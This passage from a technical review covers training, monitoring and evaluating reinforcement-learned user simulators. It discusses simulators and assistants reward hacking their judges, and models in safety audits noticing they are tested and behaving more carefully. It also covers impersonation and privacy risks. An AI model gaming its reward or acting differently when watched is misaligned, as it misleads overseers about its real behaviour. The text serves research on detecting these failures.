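The KL penalty could hardly have prevented this loss. To change a pass rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a simulator must move from its starting model by a divergence of at least

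$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1 - p_1) \log \frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0}$$

With the frozen discriminator, the rate fell from 68.2% to 11.3%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.71 per conversation. At a weight of 0.001, the minimum penalty is 0.0007, while passing the discriminator earns a reward of 1. Even at a weight of 0.1, the minimum is only 0.07. Real training also changes many other things, so the actual penalty is larger than the minimum. But a penalty strong enough to protect naturalness would also hold back coverage, because it applies to every change, good or bad.

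A developer can instead add a supervised loss to the objective, which keeps training the simulator on real human turns during reinforcement learning and protects different things. The table shows how much each measure rises before any weighting, assuming that the warm-started simulator initially behaves like real users.

| Change during reinforcement learning | KL divergence from the warm start | Supervised loss |
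|---|---|---|
| Changes of subject fall from 19% to 0.1% of messages | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| An exploit rises from one in a million to 10% of messages | 1.06 | 0.11 |

Like backward KL, the penalty mainly discourages new behaviour, while the supervised loss, like forward KL, mainly discourages the loss of existing behaviour. The supervised loss is therefore better at preventing collapse to stereotyped outputs but worse at preventing reward hacking. It also pulls the simulator back towards everything in the corpus, including the wandering and badly timed endings that reinforcement learning is supposed to correct.

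Combining the two kinds of training is difficult, and Wang and colleagues dropped the supervised loss to keep training stable. Hao and colleagues tried adding correct examples to their tool-using agents' groups of attempts. If eight attempts fail and the trainer adds one success, the rewards are no longer tied, and the success gets an advantage of +2.83 while each failure gets −0.35. But the model didn't write the added example and may assign it a very low probability, and this mismatch often caused problems.

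Alternating between supervised and reinforcement learning worked better. When every attempt at a task failed, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on the correct solution, then returned to reinforcement learning. This made training much more stable, but the agents did worse on tests whose format or content differed from the training data. A simulator trained this way could also depend more on the kinds of conversation in its corpus.

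## Monitoring a training run

Even after a good warm start, reinforcement learning can make a simulator lose its humanlike habits within a few dozen steps. Developers usually check the average training reward first, but it can look normal during any of the three failures.

The reward rises during reward hacking, just as it does when the simulator improves. In one of the runs Verma describes, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

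The average reward also hides all-fail groups. If a pass-or-fail reward averages 0.2, the simulator might always pass one task in five and always fail the rest, so every reply in a group would get the same reward. The average can hide collapse too, because a hundred replies that each score 0.6 have the same average whether they are all different or identical.

When the developer keeps retraining the discriminator, rewards from different stages aren't comparable. The new discriminator detects simulated conversations that the old one missed, so the naturalness reward can drop even though the simulator hasn't changed.

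### Scores from a held-out judge

A held-out judge scores samples of the simulator's output but never contributes to the reward. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, the simulator is probably exploiting its training judge. Verma describes a typical case in which the reward holds steady or rises, the KL divergence grows, the text degenerates into loops, and an independent judge's score falls. He places this between steps 50 and 150, but his experience comes from small runs on tasks with checkable answers, so the timing may differ for simulators.

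An exploit that works on the training judge can also work on a held-out judge, as happened with the strong judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments on assistants. A held-out judge may also be less independent than it appears. Wang and colleagues' held-out judge shared most of the training judge's criteria. Gul and colleagues measured coverage with a stronger model than the one used in training, but they measured quality with the same 9-billion-parameter model that had helped to set the quality reward. Some of the rise in measured quality, from 75.9% to 89.8%, may therefore reflect that model's mistakes.

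An easy way to check this is to score real conversations with every judge. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and how well it fitted the user. On Chat, their Turing-trained simulator scored higher than real people, so a high score on that measure isn't evidence of realism. Real users also scored only 87.9% on Gul and colleagues' quality check, while the simulator trained on ratings from 1 to 5 scored 98.0% and rarely passed for human. For measures like these, the target should be the real users' score rather than the maximum.

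A simulator's score and the human score it is compared with have to come from the same judge. In Gul and colleagues' work, coverage of real conversations was 85.6% on the validation set with the training judge and 96.0% on the test set with the stronger judge. The conversations differed too, but a developer who compared a simulator's score from one judge with a human score from the other could be wrong by about ten points.

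Small samples cause further mistakes. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when he evaluated 500. Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates its score. If six checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The developer should therefore score the chosen checkpoint again on new conversations.

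### The log-probability of real human turns

The developer can also set aside real conversations and measure how likely the simulator finds the human turns in them. For a context $x$ and a real turn $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over the whole set. Like the likelihood reward, it ignores the simulator's own replies, so flattery and padding can't raise it. In Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models, it fell as the reward rose.

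The log-probability of real users' replies also falls when the simulator collapses. In the earlier example, where 70% of real users answer a question and 30% ask one back, the expected log-probability falls from −0.61 to −0.93 if the simulator drifts from answering 70% of the time to 95%.

However, a fall doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. Reinforcement learning is partly meant to keep the simulator on task, and real users sometimes go off task. As the simulator learns to stay on task, it will assign lower probability to those off-task human messages.

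The measure can also miss failures because the context always comes from a real conversation. A simulator that writes a strange opening message and then loses track of its own conversation may still predict real turns well. If the simulator reasons before it replies, the developer has to average over several samples of its reasoning.

### Tied groups and token entropy

The training program can log two signals at every step with almost no extra computation. The first is the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to research questions on the web, notes that equal rewards also give zero advantages in RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Switching to RLOO would therefore not remove the need for this log.

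The log should record the number of all-fail groups, in which every attempt fails, separately from the number of all-pass groups. More all-fail groups mean that the tasks are too hard, while more all-pass groups mean that the simulator has learned either the tasks or how to exploit errors in the judge's scoring. If the reward has several parts, each part needs its own counts, because attempts that tie on naturalness can still get different total rewards when their coverage differs. These counts should include tied groups that are later filtered out, and should be broken down by type of task or user.

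The share is noisy from step to step. UserLM-2.0 trained on 64 groups at a time, so a true rate of 50% could easily appear as 38% or 62%. Averaging over ten steps narrows the range to 46% to 54%. A low share can also be falsely reassuring, because a judge whose scores vary at random breaks ties without adding useful signal.

The second signal is token entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$, and the log records the average over all the tokens the simulator writes. In Verma's coding run, it fell from 0.42 to 0.03. The entropies of successive tokens add up, so for a 20-token message these values correspond to totals of 8.4 and 0.6. If they are natural logarithms, the first is equivalent to choosing among about 4,400 equally likely messages, and the second to choosing between fewer than two.

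Entropy is useful for detecting a sudden collapse but is a poor measure of human variety. A simulator that varies its spelling but always asks the same follow-up question can keep its entropy high. Some decline in entropy is also normal as a model becomes more confident. The log should report entropy separately for reasoning and replies, because long, varied reasoning can hide a stock reply. Entropy should also be measured at a fixed temperature, since lowering the temperature usually reduces it even when the model hasn't changed.

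### Length, turn count and early disclosure

Message length and the number of turns are easy to compare with real conversations, and Gul and colleagues used them to choose the final version of UserLM-2.0. Every 25 steps, they simulated four conversations for each validation intent. They considered only checkpoints with at least 85% coverage, roughly the real users' score, and chose the one whose message lengths and turn counts were closest to real users'.

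They compared whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the histograms for real and simulated conversations. Averages alone can hide a collapse. If half of real messages have 10 words and half have 60, a simulator that always writes 35 words has exactly the right average. The histograms don't overlap, though, so the divergence takes its maximum value, $\log 2$, or 0.69.

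This measure showed that the runs with a frozen discriminator or a prompted judge moved steadily away from real users, mainly because their messages grew longer. Verma warns that length can also increase because of how the loss averages over tokens, so longer messages don't prove that the judge is the cause.

The measure did not detect every problem. A simulator trained without the coverage and termination rewards kept its lengths and turn counts close to those of real users throughout training, but few of its conversations were valid, and a classifier trained to recognise the simulator did so very easily. Matching human lengths and turn counts is therefore a minimum requirement, and it becomes weaker evidence once a developer has used it to choose the checkpoint.

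The share of sub-goals conveyed in the first message can show whether a simulator is raising its coverage by stating the whole task at once. A judge model marks which sub-goals each message conveys, and the developer compares the first message's share with the real users' 56%. The mix of tasks has to stay the same between checkpoints, because a one-part task will usually be complete after one message. A simulator that conveys everything in the first message of half its conversations and almost nothing in the first message of the rest will still have an average close to the real users'.

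The same annotations show when a simulator overshoots. After reinforcement learning, the share of messages that conveyed no sub-goal fell from 18.6% to 4.3%, below the real users' 6.9%. The typical number of words per sub-goal rose from 54 to 59, further from the real users' 34.

### UserLM-2.0's conflicting naturalness scores

Gul and colleagues ran Pangram on roughly the first 100 words of the user's messages. They also used a specific detector for each simulator, trained on that simulator's conversations, and a general detector trained on conversations from all the simulators. The table shows each detector's average score, where 100 means fully human, and the share of conversations that at least one detector scored at 50 or more.

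| Simulator | Specific | General | Pangram | Passes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Trained without the naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Trained without the termination reward | 1.8 | 8.5 | 68.7 | 71.0% |
| Trained without the coverage and termination rewards | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2% |
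| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% |

After reinforcement learning, two of the three scores fell, yet the pass rate rose. This can happen because whether a conversation passes depends only on the highest of its three scores. Suppose one conversation scores 60, 70 and 40 before training and 10, 30 and 90 afterwards, passing both times. Another fails with 20, 30 and 40 before training and passes with 5, 20 and 60 afterwards. Across the two conversations, the pass rate doubles while the average score from the first detector falls from 40 to 7.5.

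UserLM-2.0's average score of 9.4 on the specific detector also limits how many of its conversations could have passed. At most 18.8% can have scored 50 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 9.4 even if all the others scored zero. At least 53 of the 71.8 percentage points therefore come from conversations that this detector rated more likely simulated than real. If a valid conversation had to pass this detector, UserLM-2.0's validity rate could be at most 18.8%, compared with the reported 46.2%.

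The gain was also uneven. The pass rate fell from 96% to 95% on tasks with one sub-goal but rose from 38% to 53% on tasks with seven. On the seven-sub-goal tasks, Pangram's score rose from 20 to 45, while the specific detector's fell from 10 to 5.

A lenient rule has some justification, because every detector makes mistakes about real people, and requiring a pass from all three would reject some genuine conversations. But with the lenient rule, the choice of detectors can decide which simulator looks best. The simulator trained without the coverage and termination rewards has the highest pass rate in the table, yet its specific score is lower than that of the simulator trained without a naturalness reward. The paper reports all three scores, which is much more informative than reporting the pass rate alone.

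The specific scores imply that UserLM-2.0's conversations still contain regularities that a small classifier could learn from about 3,200 simulated examples, but they don't show what those regularities are. The scores of 25.3 and 9.4 come from two different classifiers, so they show that each simulator is recognisable and that UserLM-2.0 is probably more so.

A developer could narrow down what distinguishes simulated messages from real ones by training more classifiers on altered text. If removing capitals and punctuation from both made them much harder to tell apart, the difference would be mostly in how the messages are typed. If a classifier given only message lengths did nearly as well as one given the words, the difference would be in the lengths.

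### What human checks can certify

People are not especially good at telling a simulator from a real user. Wang and colleagues compared majority votes from their study of 360 participants with verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 50 target users from each collection. Sonnet matched or beat the participants at picking the real user's reply in all cases but one, the Turing-trained simulator on Chat, where the two did about equally well.

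This comparison somewhat favours the model because the researchers left out cases in which Sonnet gave the middle score of 4, while each participant had to choose. With only 50 users, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of up to about 14 points.

For each choice on Reddit, participants saw an average of nearly 1,700 words of history and context, and they typically spent under a minute on the final page. Wang and colleagues treat the study as support for broad trends, especially on Reddit, and not as conclusive evidence.

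A win rate of 50% therefore certifies something fairly narrow, that participants like these, reading one pair of replies at a time, did not pick the real one more often than chance. Suppose they recognise the simulated reply with certainty in a share $d$ of cases and guess in the rest. The simulator's win rate is then

$$w = \frac{1 - d}{2}$$

The Turing-trained simulator's win rate on Reddit was 0.50, with a lower limit of about 0.45. Even under this simple model, that lower limit means people could be recognising one simulated reply in ten. An average of 50% could also come from an equal mix of replies that people choose 70% of the time and others they choose 30% of the time.

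A study should also include a simulator whose replies participants can detect. On Reddit, participants picked the warm-started model's reply only 41% of the time, so they could detect at least some simulated replies. On Chat, no simulator scored clearly below 50%, so the win rates don't show that participants could detect any simulated replies there.

A win rate on single replies also doesn't measure variety or behaviour over a whole conversation. To judge these, people would need to see several complete conversations from the same simulator together. It may help to choose people who often use ChatGPT for writing. Gul and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues, which found that such people detect AI text accurately.

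Wang and colleagues' study cost about $2,880, or $480 per simulator per collection. A study like this is affordable as a final check but too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training.

### Reading the transcripts

A developer can read transcripts much more often, and reading them can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Gul and colleagues noticed the collapse of their frozen-discriminator simulator by reading its transcripts.

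A few transcripts are not enough to rule out an exploit. To have a 95% chance of seeing one that appears in 5% of conversations, a developer has to read 59 conversations chosen at random, or 299 if it appears in 1%. Developers can find exploits faster by reading the conversations with the highest rewards and those on which the training judge and the held-out judge disagree most. They also need a random sample to estimate how common any problem is.

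Reading all the rollouts in a group side by side also makes collapse easier to notice. A single polite request for a table of cheap train fares looks normal, but eight such requests from the same task intent suggest collapse.

### Responding to an alarm

The first response to an alarm should be to check that it is real, by scoring more conversations and looking for software faults. Verma describes runs in which evaluation scores fell only because training and evaluation formatted the prompt differently. A normal training log does not rule out a fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a GRPO bug that corrupted updates while the loss fell normally.

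If the alarm is real and the simulator was good enough earlier, the developer can stop and keep the best earlier checkpoint. This is the simplest protection against reward hacking, but it requires frequent evaluations. With an evaluation every 25 steps, a rule that waits for two bad results in a row can react about 50 steps late, nearly a third of UserLM-2.0's 156-step run. The frozen discriminator was fully exploited within 75 steps, and Verma's coding model collapsed within 30. Checking entropy, ties and length at every step helps to detect problems sooner.

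To continue training, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the decline and correct the cause. Without that correction, the same reward will push the simulator in the same direction again. After reward hacking, the developer needs to retrain the judge on examples of the exploit or add a new limit to the reward. If the judge is retrained, the developer should rescore the old checkpoints with it, since the old judge's scores are not comparable with the new ones. Returning to an earlier checkpoint does little to fix all-fail groups, which call for easier tasks, partial credit or a better warm start.

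Tai and colleagues automated the return for their research agents, which could take up to 75 rounds of searching and other tool use to answer a question. The trigger requires two conditions to hold for several checks in a row:

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

Here $\bar H_u$ is the recent average entropy at step $u$, $\bar a_u$ is the recent average score for correct answers, $w$ is the number of steps in the averaging window, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are tolerances. The trigger fires when entropy has dropped sharply and the answers have stopped improving. The second condition keeps it from firing when the agent is just becoming more confident in something that works.

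When the trigger fires, the program restores the model and the optimiser state (the running averages that guide each update) from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. It then strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy recovered, and by step 25 validation performance was higher than in the original continuation. Both settings changed at once in a single run, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

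Tai and colleagues did not test this on dialogue simulators, and it would need changes to work there. A simulator that is exploiting its judge can lose variety while its reward keeps rising, and then the second condition would never hold. Replacing $\bar a$ with a held-out judge's score, and firing when that score is flat or falling, would fit better. The entropy bonus also encourages unlikely words whether or not a person would use them.

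The thresholds in the table below are illustrative. A developer should set them from the warm-started model's scores, the real users' scores and the normal variation between evaluations.

| Signal | Likely failure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the held-out judge's score falls at two evaluations in a row | Reward hacking | Stop, return to a checkpoint before the fall, and repair or retrain the judge |
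| Log-probability of real turns falls by more than 0.3 per token | Reward hacking or collapse | Compare with the held-out score and read transcripts |
| Every attempt fails in more than half of groups over ten steps | All-fail groups | Use easier tasks, partial credit or a better warm start |
| Every attempt passes in more than half of groups, but a new classifier still recognises the simulator | Reward hacking | Retrain the discriminator |
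| Token entropy halves within 25 steps | Collapse | Compare rollouts within groups, then return to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward or learning rate |
| Divergence in length or turn count doubles | Reward hacking or collapse | Read transcripts and limit length if necessary |
| First messages convey over 10 points more of the task than real users' do | Reward hacking of coverage | Put less detail in the task intent or give naturalness more weight |
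| Specific detector's score falls while Pangram's rises | Collapse or a new quirk | Train classifiers on altered text to find the pattern |

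## What a flawed simulator does to the systems that rely on it

A simulator that passes every check during its own training will still differ from real users in some ways. An assistant trained with it may learn to do well with the simulator rather than with people, and a benchmark or safety audit that uses it may produce wrong results about the model being tested.

### One assistant, several simulated users

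Suh and colleagues measured how the simulator affects assistants by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm, but a different simulated user for each copy. Every simulator was built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The basic role-player had only a prompt to act as a user. Two variants also had a real person's opening message or instructions about behaviour, such as to be impatient. The team also fine-tuned the model on human turns from WildChat, which amounts to a warm start with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

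They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, the person chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. The human study covered only the untrained assistant and those trained with the basic role-player or the fine-tuned simulator. The table also gives results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chatbot conversations, and the training judges' scores out of 100 for each assistant's conversations with two different simulators.

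| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant, chosen by people | Same, on WildBench | Score with the basic role-player | Score with a new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 50.6 ± 4.2% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with a real opening message | – | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with behaviour instructions | – | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
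| Fine-tuned on human turns | 58.1 ± 3.8% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

Training an assistant with the basic role-player raised its score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both of these, choosing it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

The four trained assistants score almost equally when tested with the basic role-player. The new fine-tuned simulator, which was not used to train any of them, separates them clearly and ranks them in the same order as WildBench. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy check, although this simulator's training data came from the same chatbot service as the WildBench tasks.

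The check puts the assistants in the right order but overstates the gain. Even when tested with the new simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people saw no improvement. The judges that gave these scores also provided the training reward, so the assistant may also have learned to produce responses they score highly.

On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not significant. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters significantly improved the assistant trained with it, raising its win rate against the untrained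 assistant from 67.9% to 75.0%. A bigger role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant.

This is good evidence for warm starts, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would then make a simulator more or less useful, because Suh and colleagues didn't train one that way. It could have done either for UserLM-2.0, which conveys more of its task than its warm-started version but is easier for a dedicated classifier to recognise. To find out, someone could train one assistant with each version and have people compare the two assistants. The human study would also need to cover more than writing.

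### When the user is too predictable

An assistant can exploit a simulated user even when no judge scores its answers. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents to change records in a database. A program compared the database with the correct one, so polite but useless answers earned no reward. The agents still depended on the simulated user for information, and they could learn to phrase their questions in ways that drew extra hints from that particular model.

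To test for this, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 turns odds of 2 to 1 between two tokens into 1,024 to 1, so the simulator nearly always produces its most likely wording. The low-temperature simulator is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one that has collapsed to stereotyped outputs.

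The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then dropped sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test user, its score stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the decline. With GPT-4.1 as the test user, the agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 maintained or improved its score and eventually overtook the other agent.

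The experiment had no human users, and a higher temperature makes a simulator more random without making it more like a person. But the experiment shows that a lack of variety in the simulated user can harm an agent even when the reward is exact. Retraining the discriminator or sampling behaviour from real data should help, since both add kinds of variety that people show. Regular tests with a different simulator would show the developer when to stop training. A more direct experiment would train the agent with a simulator that had collapsed during its own training, then test the agent with people.

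The same problem affects published comparisons. The main LOGIGEN agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user. The agent had already trained for 1,000 steps with DeepSeek-V3.2 in that role. The paper compares this score with GPT-5's 80.0%, which came from a test with GPT-4.1 as the user.

### Users who accept wrong answers

Some simulated users receive the correct answer in their prompt so they can tell when the assistant has reached it. Training can then go wrong because the simulated user may give the answer away or accept a wrong one out of politeness. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes both faults in prompted simulators but doesn't report how often either occurs.

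A 4-billion-parameter assistant was trained on document editing and mathematics tutoring. The editing score, BLEU, measures how closely the final document's wording matches a reference version.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6% |
| Fixed conversations, no simulator | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4% |
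| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing and wordier, going from about 2,470 tokens to 4,000. The assistant improved at mathematics, where the gap between the two simulators was within the variation between runs. Suh and colleagues' results were similar, with large differences in editing and none in mathematics. But LOGIGEN suggests that a checkable answer is not enough to protect an assistant. The harm probably depends on how much success at the task relies on what the user says.

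Wang, Yuan and colleagues calibrated their simulator on conversations from another simulator, Qwen3-235B, according to the paper's appendix. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The result therefore shows that an assistant does better when the simulated user it trains with resembles the one it is tested with. The paper describes the calibrated simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but the result doesn't show that calibration made the assistant better at serving people.

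The paper also derives a limit on how misleading a simulator can be:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the assistant's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, $H$ is the number of turns, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn. The error $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next user message at turn $i$ are from a real user's. Earlier errors have larger weights because they affect every later turn. If the error is $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

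That growth assumes a reward at every turn. The paper's experiments rewarded the assistant only for the final result, in which case the same reasoning gives $R_{\max} \sum_i \delta_i$, which merely doubles. Both expressions are upper limits, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

Giving the simulator only a general task intent, as UserLM-2.0 does, makes it less likely to leak the answer, but it then can't always detect when the assistant is wrong. Where a correct answer exists, a developer can count how often the simulated user accepts a wrong answer and how often it states the correct one before the assistant does. These counts would need a human baseline, because real users sometimes accept wrong answers too.

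### Benchmark scores that are too high or too low

A simulated user can distort a benchmark even when no training is involved. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people, keeping the same agent, GPT-5.2, and the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Three people and 31 simulators attempted each task.

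The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A benchmark using that simulator would understate the agent's failure rate by about two-fifths. Since 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, chance may account for some of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the inflation to the simulated customers' cooperative behaviour. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers before the agent asked, and to politely try another approach where a person would complain.

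A flawed simulator could change which agent looks best. Suppose agent A always asks for missing details and succeeds 70% of the time. Agent B never asks, and succeeds 80% of the time when the user volunteers everything but only 50% of the time otherwise. B scores higher when tested with a simulator that always volunteers everything. But if real users volunteer everything in only half of conversations, B's success rate falls to 65% and A is the better agent.

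The four simulators fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success rate below the 63.6% it achieved with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow complex instructions. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulated customer that omits a required change would also lower the score, because the final database would be wrong however well the agent behaved. The study didn't count such omissions, so their share of the failures is unknown.

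These errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose people succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a simulator gives 100% and 30%. With equal numbers of each, both average 65%. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps between simulated and human success rates:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

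where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate there. In the invented example, the measure is 0.10. In the study, it was 0.081 between groups of people, 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.140 for UserLM-8b.

GPT-4o's result is surprisingly good given how little it writes like a customer. Its communication style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people, while groups of people scored 87.4 against one another. A simulator can apparently differ this much from people in style and still give roughly the right success rates, at least with this agent. The style score compares only averages over all users, so it could miss a collapse to stereotyped outputs.

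UserLM-8b did poorly on τ-bench, although Suh and colleagues got their best training partner by fine-tuning on the same kind of chatbot logs. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since a τ-bench customer has to carry out detailed instructions, while someone writing a blog post can wander without spoiling the exercise. For benchmarks like τ-bench, a warm start needs data from similar tasks, and the reward needs to include coverage. UserLM-2.0 has such a reward, but it still produces valid conversations far less often than real users do.

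Prompting may not be an easy fix either. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

Checking coverage in each benchmark conversation would help separate the agent's failures from the simulated user's. Discarding conversations with omissions would instead bias the benchmark toward shorter tasks, because longer tasks have more to omit. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the agents' ranking holds.

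Even a perfect simulated user wouldn't make the scores fully reliable. People in this study judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

### Audits that look like audits

In a safety audit, an unrealistic simulated user can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The model may then behave more carefully than it would with real people, which makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

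Each Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model plays out the scenario over several turns with the model being tested. Some clues that the scenario is a test are essential to it, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Anthropic focused on avoidable clues, such as implausible user behaviour, contradictory tool results and obviously planted temptations.

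The new version has two measures against these problems. At each turn, a prompted classifier checks the auditor's next message and requests a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. The team also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. They made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and moved them later.

They tested ten models with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) independently scored every transcript. For the Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the revised seeds alone and 47.3% with both. These reductions are relative, so if a model had originally remarked in 40% of transcripts that it was being tested, a 47.3% drop would leave about 21%.

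The team developed these measures by looking for cases where a model stated its suspicion in its reasoning, so a change that only stopped the model from mentioning the suspicion would also have counted as progress. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too, but says it has no concrete evidence yet of how much.

With greater realism, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts showed that some had missed the subtler opportunities. A lower rate of bad behaviour can therefore mean that the model was never really tested. An audit should record whether the model noticed the opportunity, and count its behaviour as safe only if it did.

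The classifier is used as a filter, not a training reward, so the auditor has little chance to learn the classifier's blind spots. Training the auditor to satisfy the classifier would bring back the risk of reward hacking. A warm start on human turns could make the simulated user's messages more natural, but ordinary chat logs probably contain few of the situations that an audit needs, and a warm start wouldn't fix inconsistent tool results. The most useful additional evidence would be a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on the model's own statements, or a comparison of its behaviour in audits and in similar real conversations.

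### Imitating a particular person

The risks described so far shrink as simulators become more realistic, but the risk of impersonation grows. Simulators trained with the Turing reward already imitate particular people well enough that participants in the human study chose the simulators' replies about half the time, and Kang and colleagues' method needs only a short sample of someone's dialogue. A fraudster could use these simulators to write to a victim's colleagues in the victim's style, or to fill a public consultation with comments that seem to come from different people.

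The participants did not know the people they read about, and they judged one reply at a time. A colleague who knows how someone writes may be much harder to fool, particularly over several messages. Testing a simulator on people who know the person being simulated, with that person's consent, would give a better estimate of the danger.

A naturalness reward makes this risk worse by default, because it trains the simulator to pass as human. A warm start on real turns has a similar effect. Developers can limit the harm by training simulators on kinds of users instead of named individuals. For example, the attributes sampled in Triaridis and colleagues' method describe behaviour that many people share.

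Detection offers some protection too, since a classifier trained on UserLM-2.0's conversations still recognises most of them. Developers could release such a classifier with their simulator. The classifier might stop working if someone fine-tuned the simulator further, so developers should test it on fine-tuned copies of the simulator before relying on it.

### Private text in simulated conversations

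A simulator that has memorised private messages can disclose them to anyone who uses it. Suh and colleagues released their fine-tuned simulators and simulated conversations along with their code. Releasing them helps other researchers check the work, but a developer must look for private text first because copies can't be recalled. Even a low rate of disclosure may be too high for a public model. If a particular phone number appears in one conversation in 100,000, someone who generates a million conversations will see it about ten times.

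An assistant trained with the simulator could pass on private details from the simulator's messages, although the usual training method limits this. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, do not train the assistant to produce the user's messages. The assistant can still learn private details that it repeats in its own replies.

This risk comes from warm starts, so changing the data is the most effective way to reduce it. A developer can remove names, addresses and other identifying details before fine-tuning, or use a training method that limits how much any one conversation can affect the model. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for long runs of words that also occur in the training corpus would discourage copying, but it would have to exempt common phrases that many real users say.

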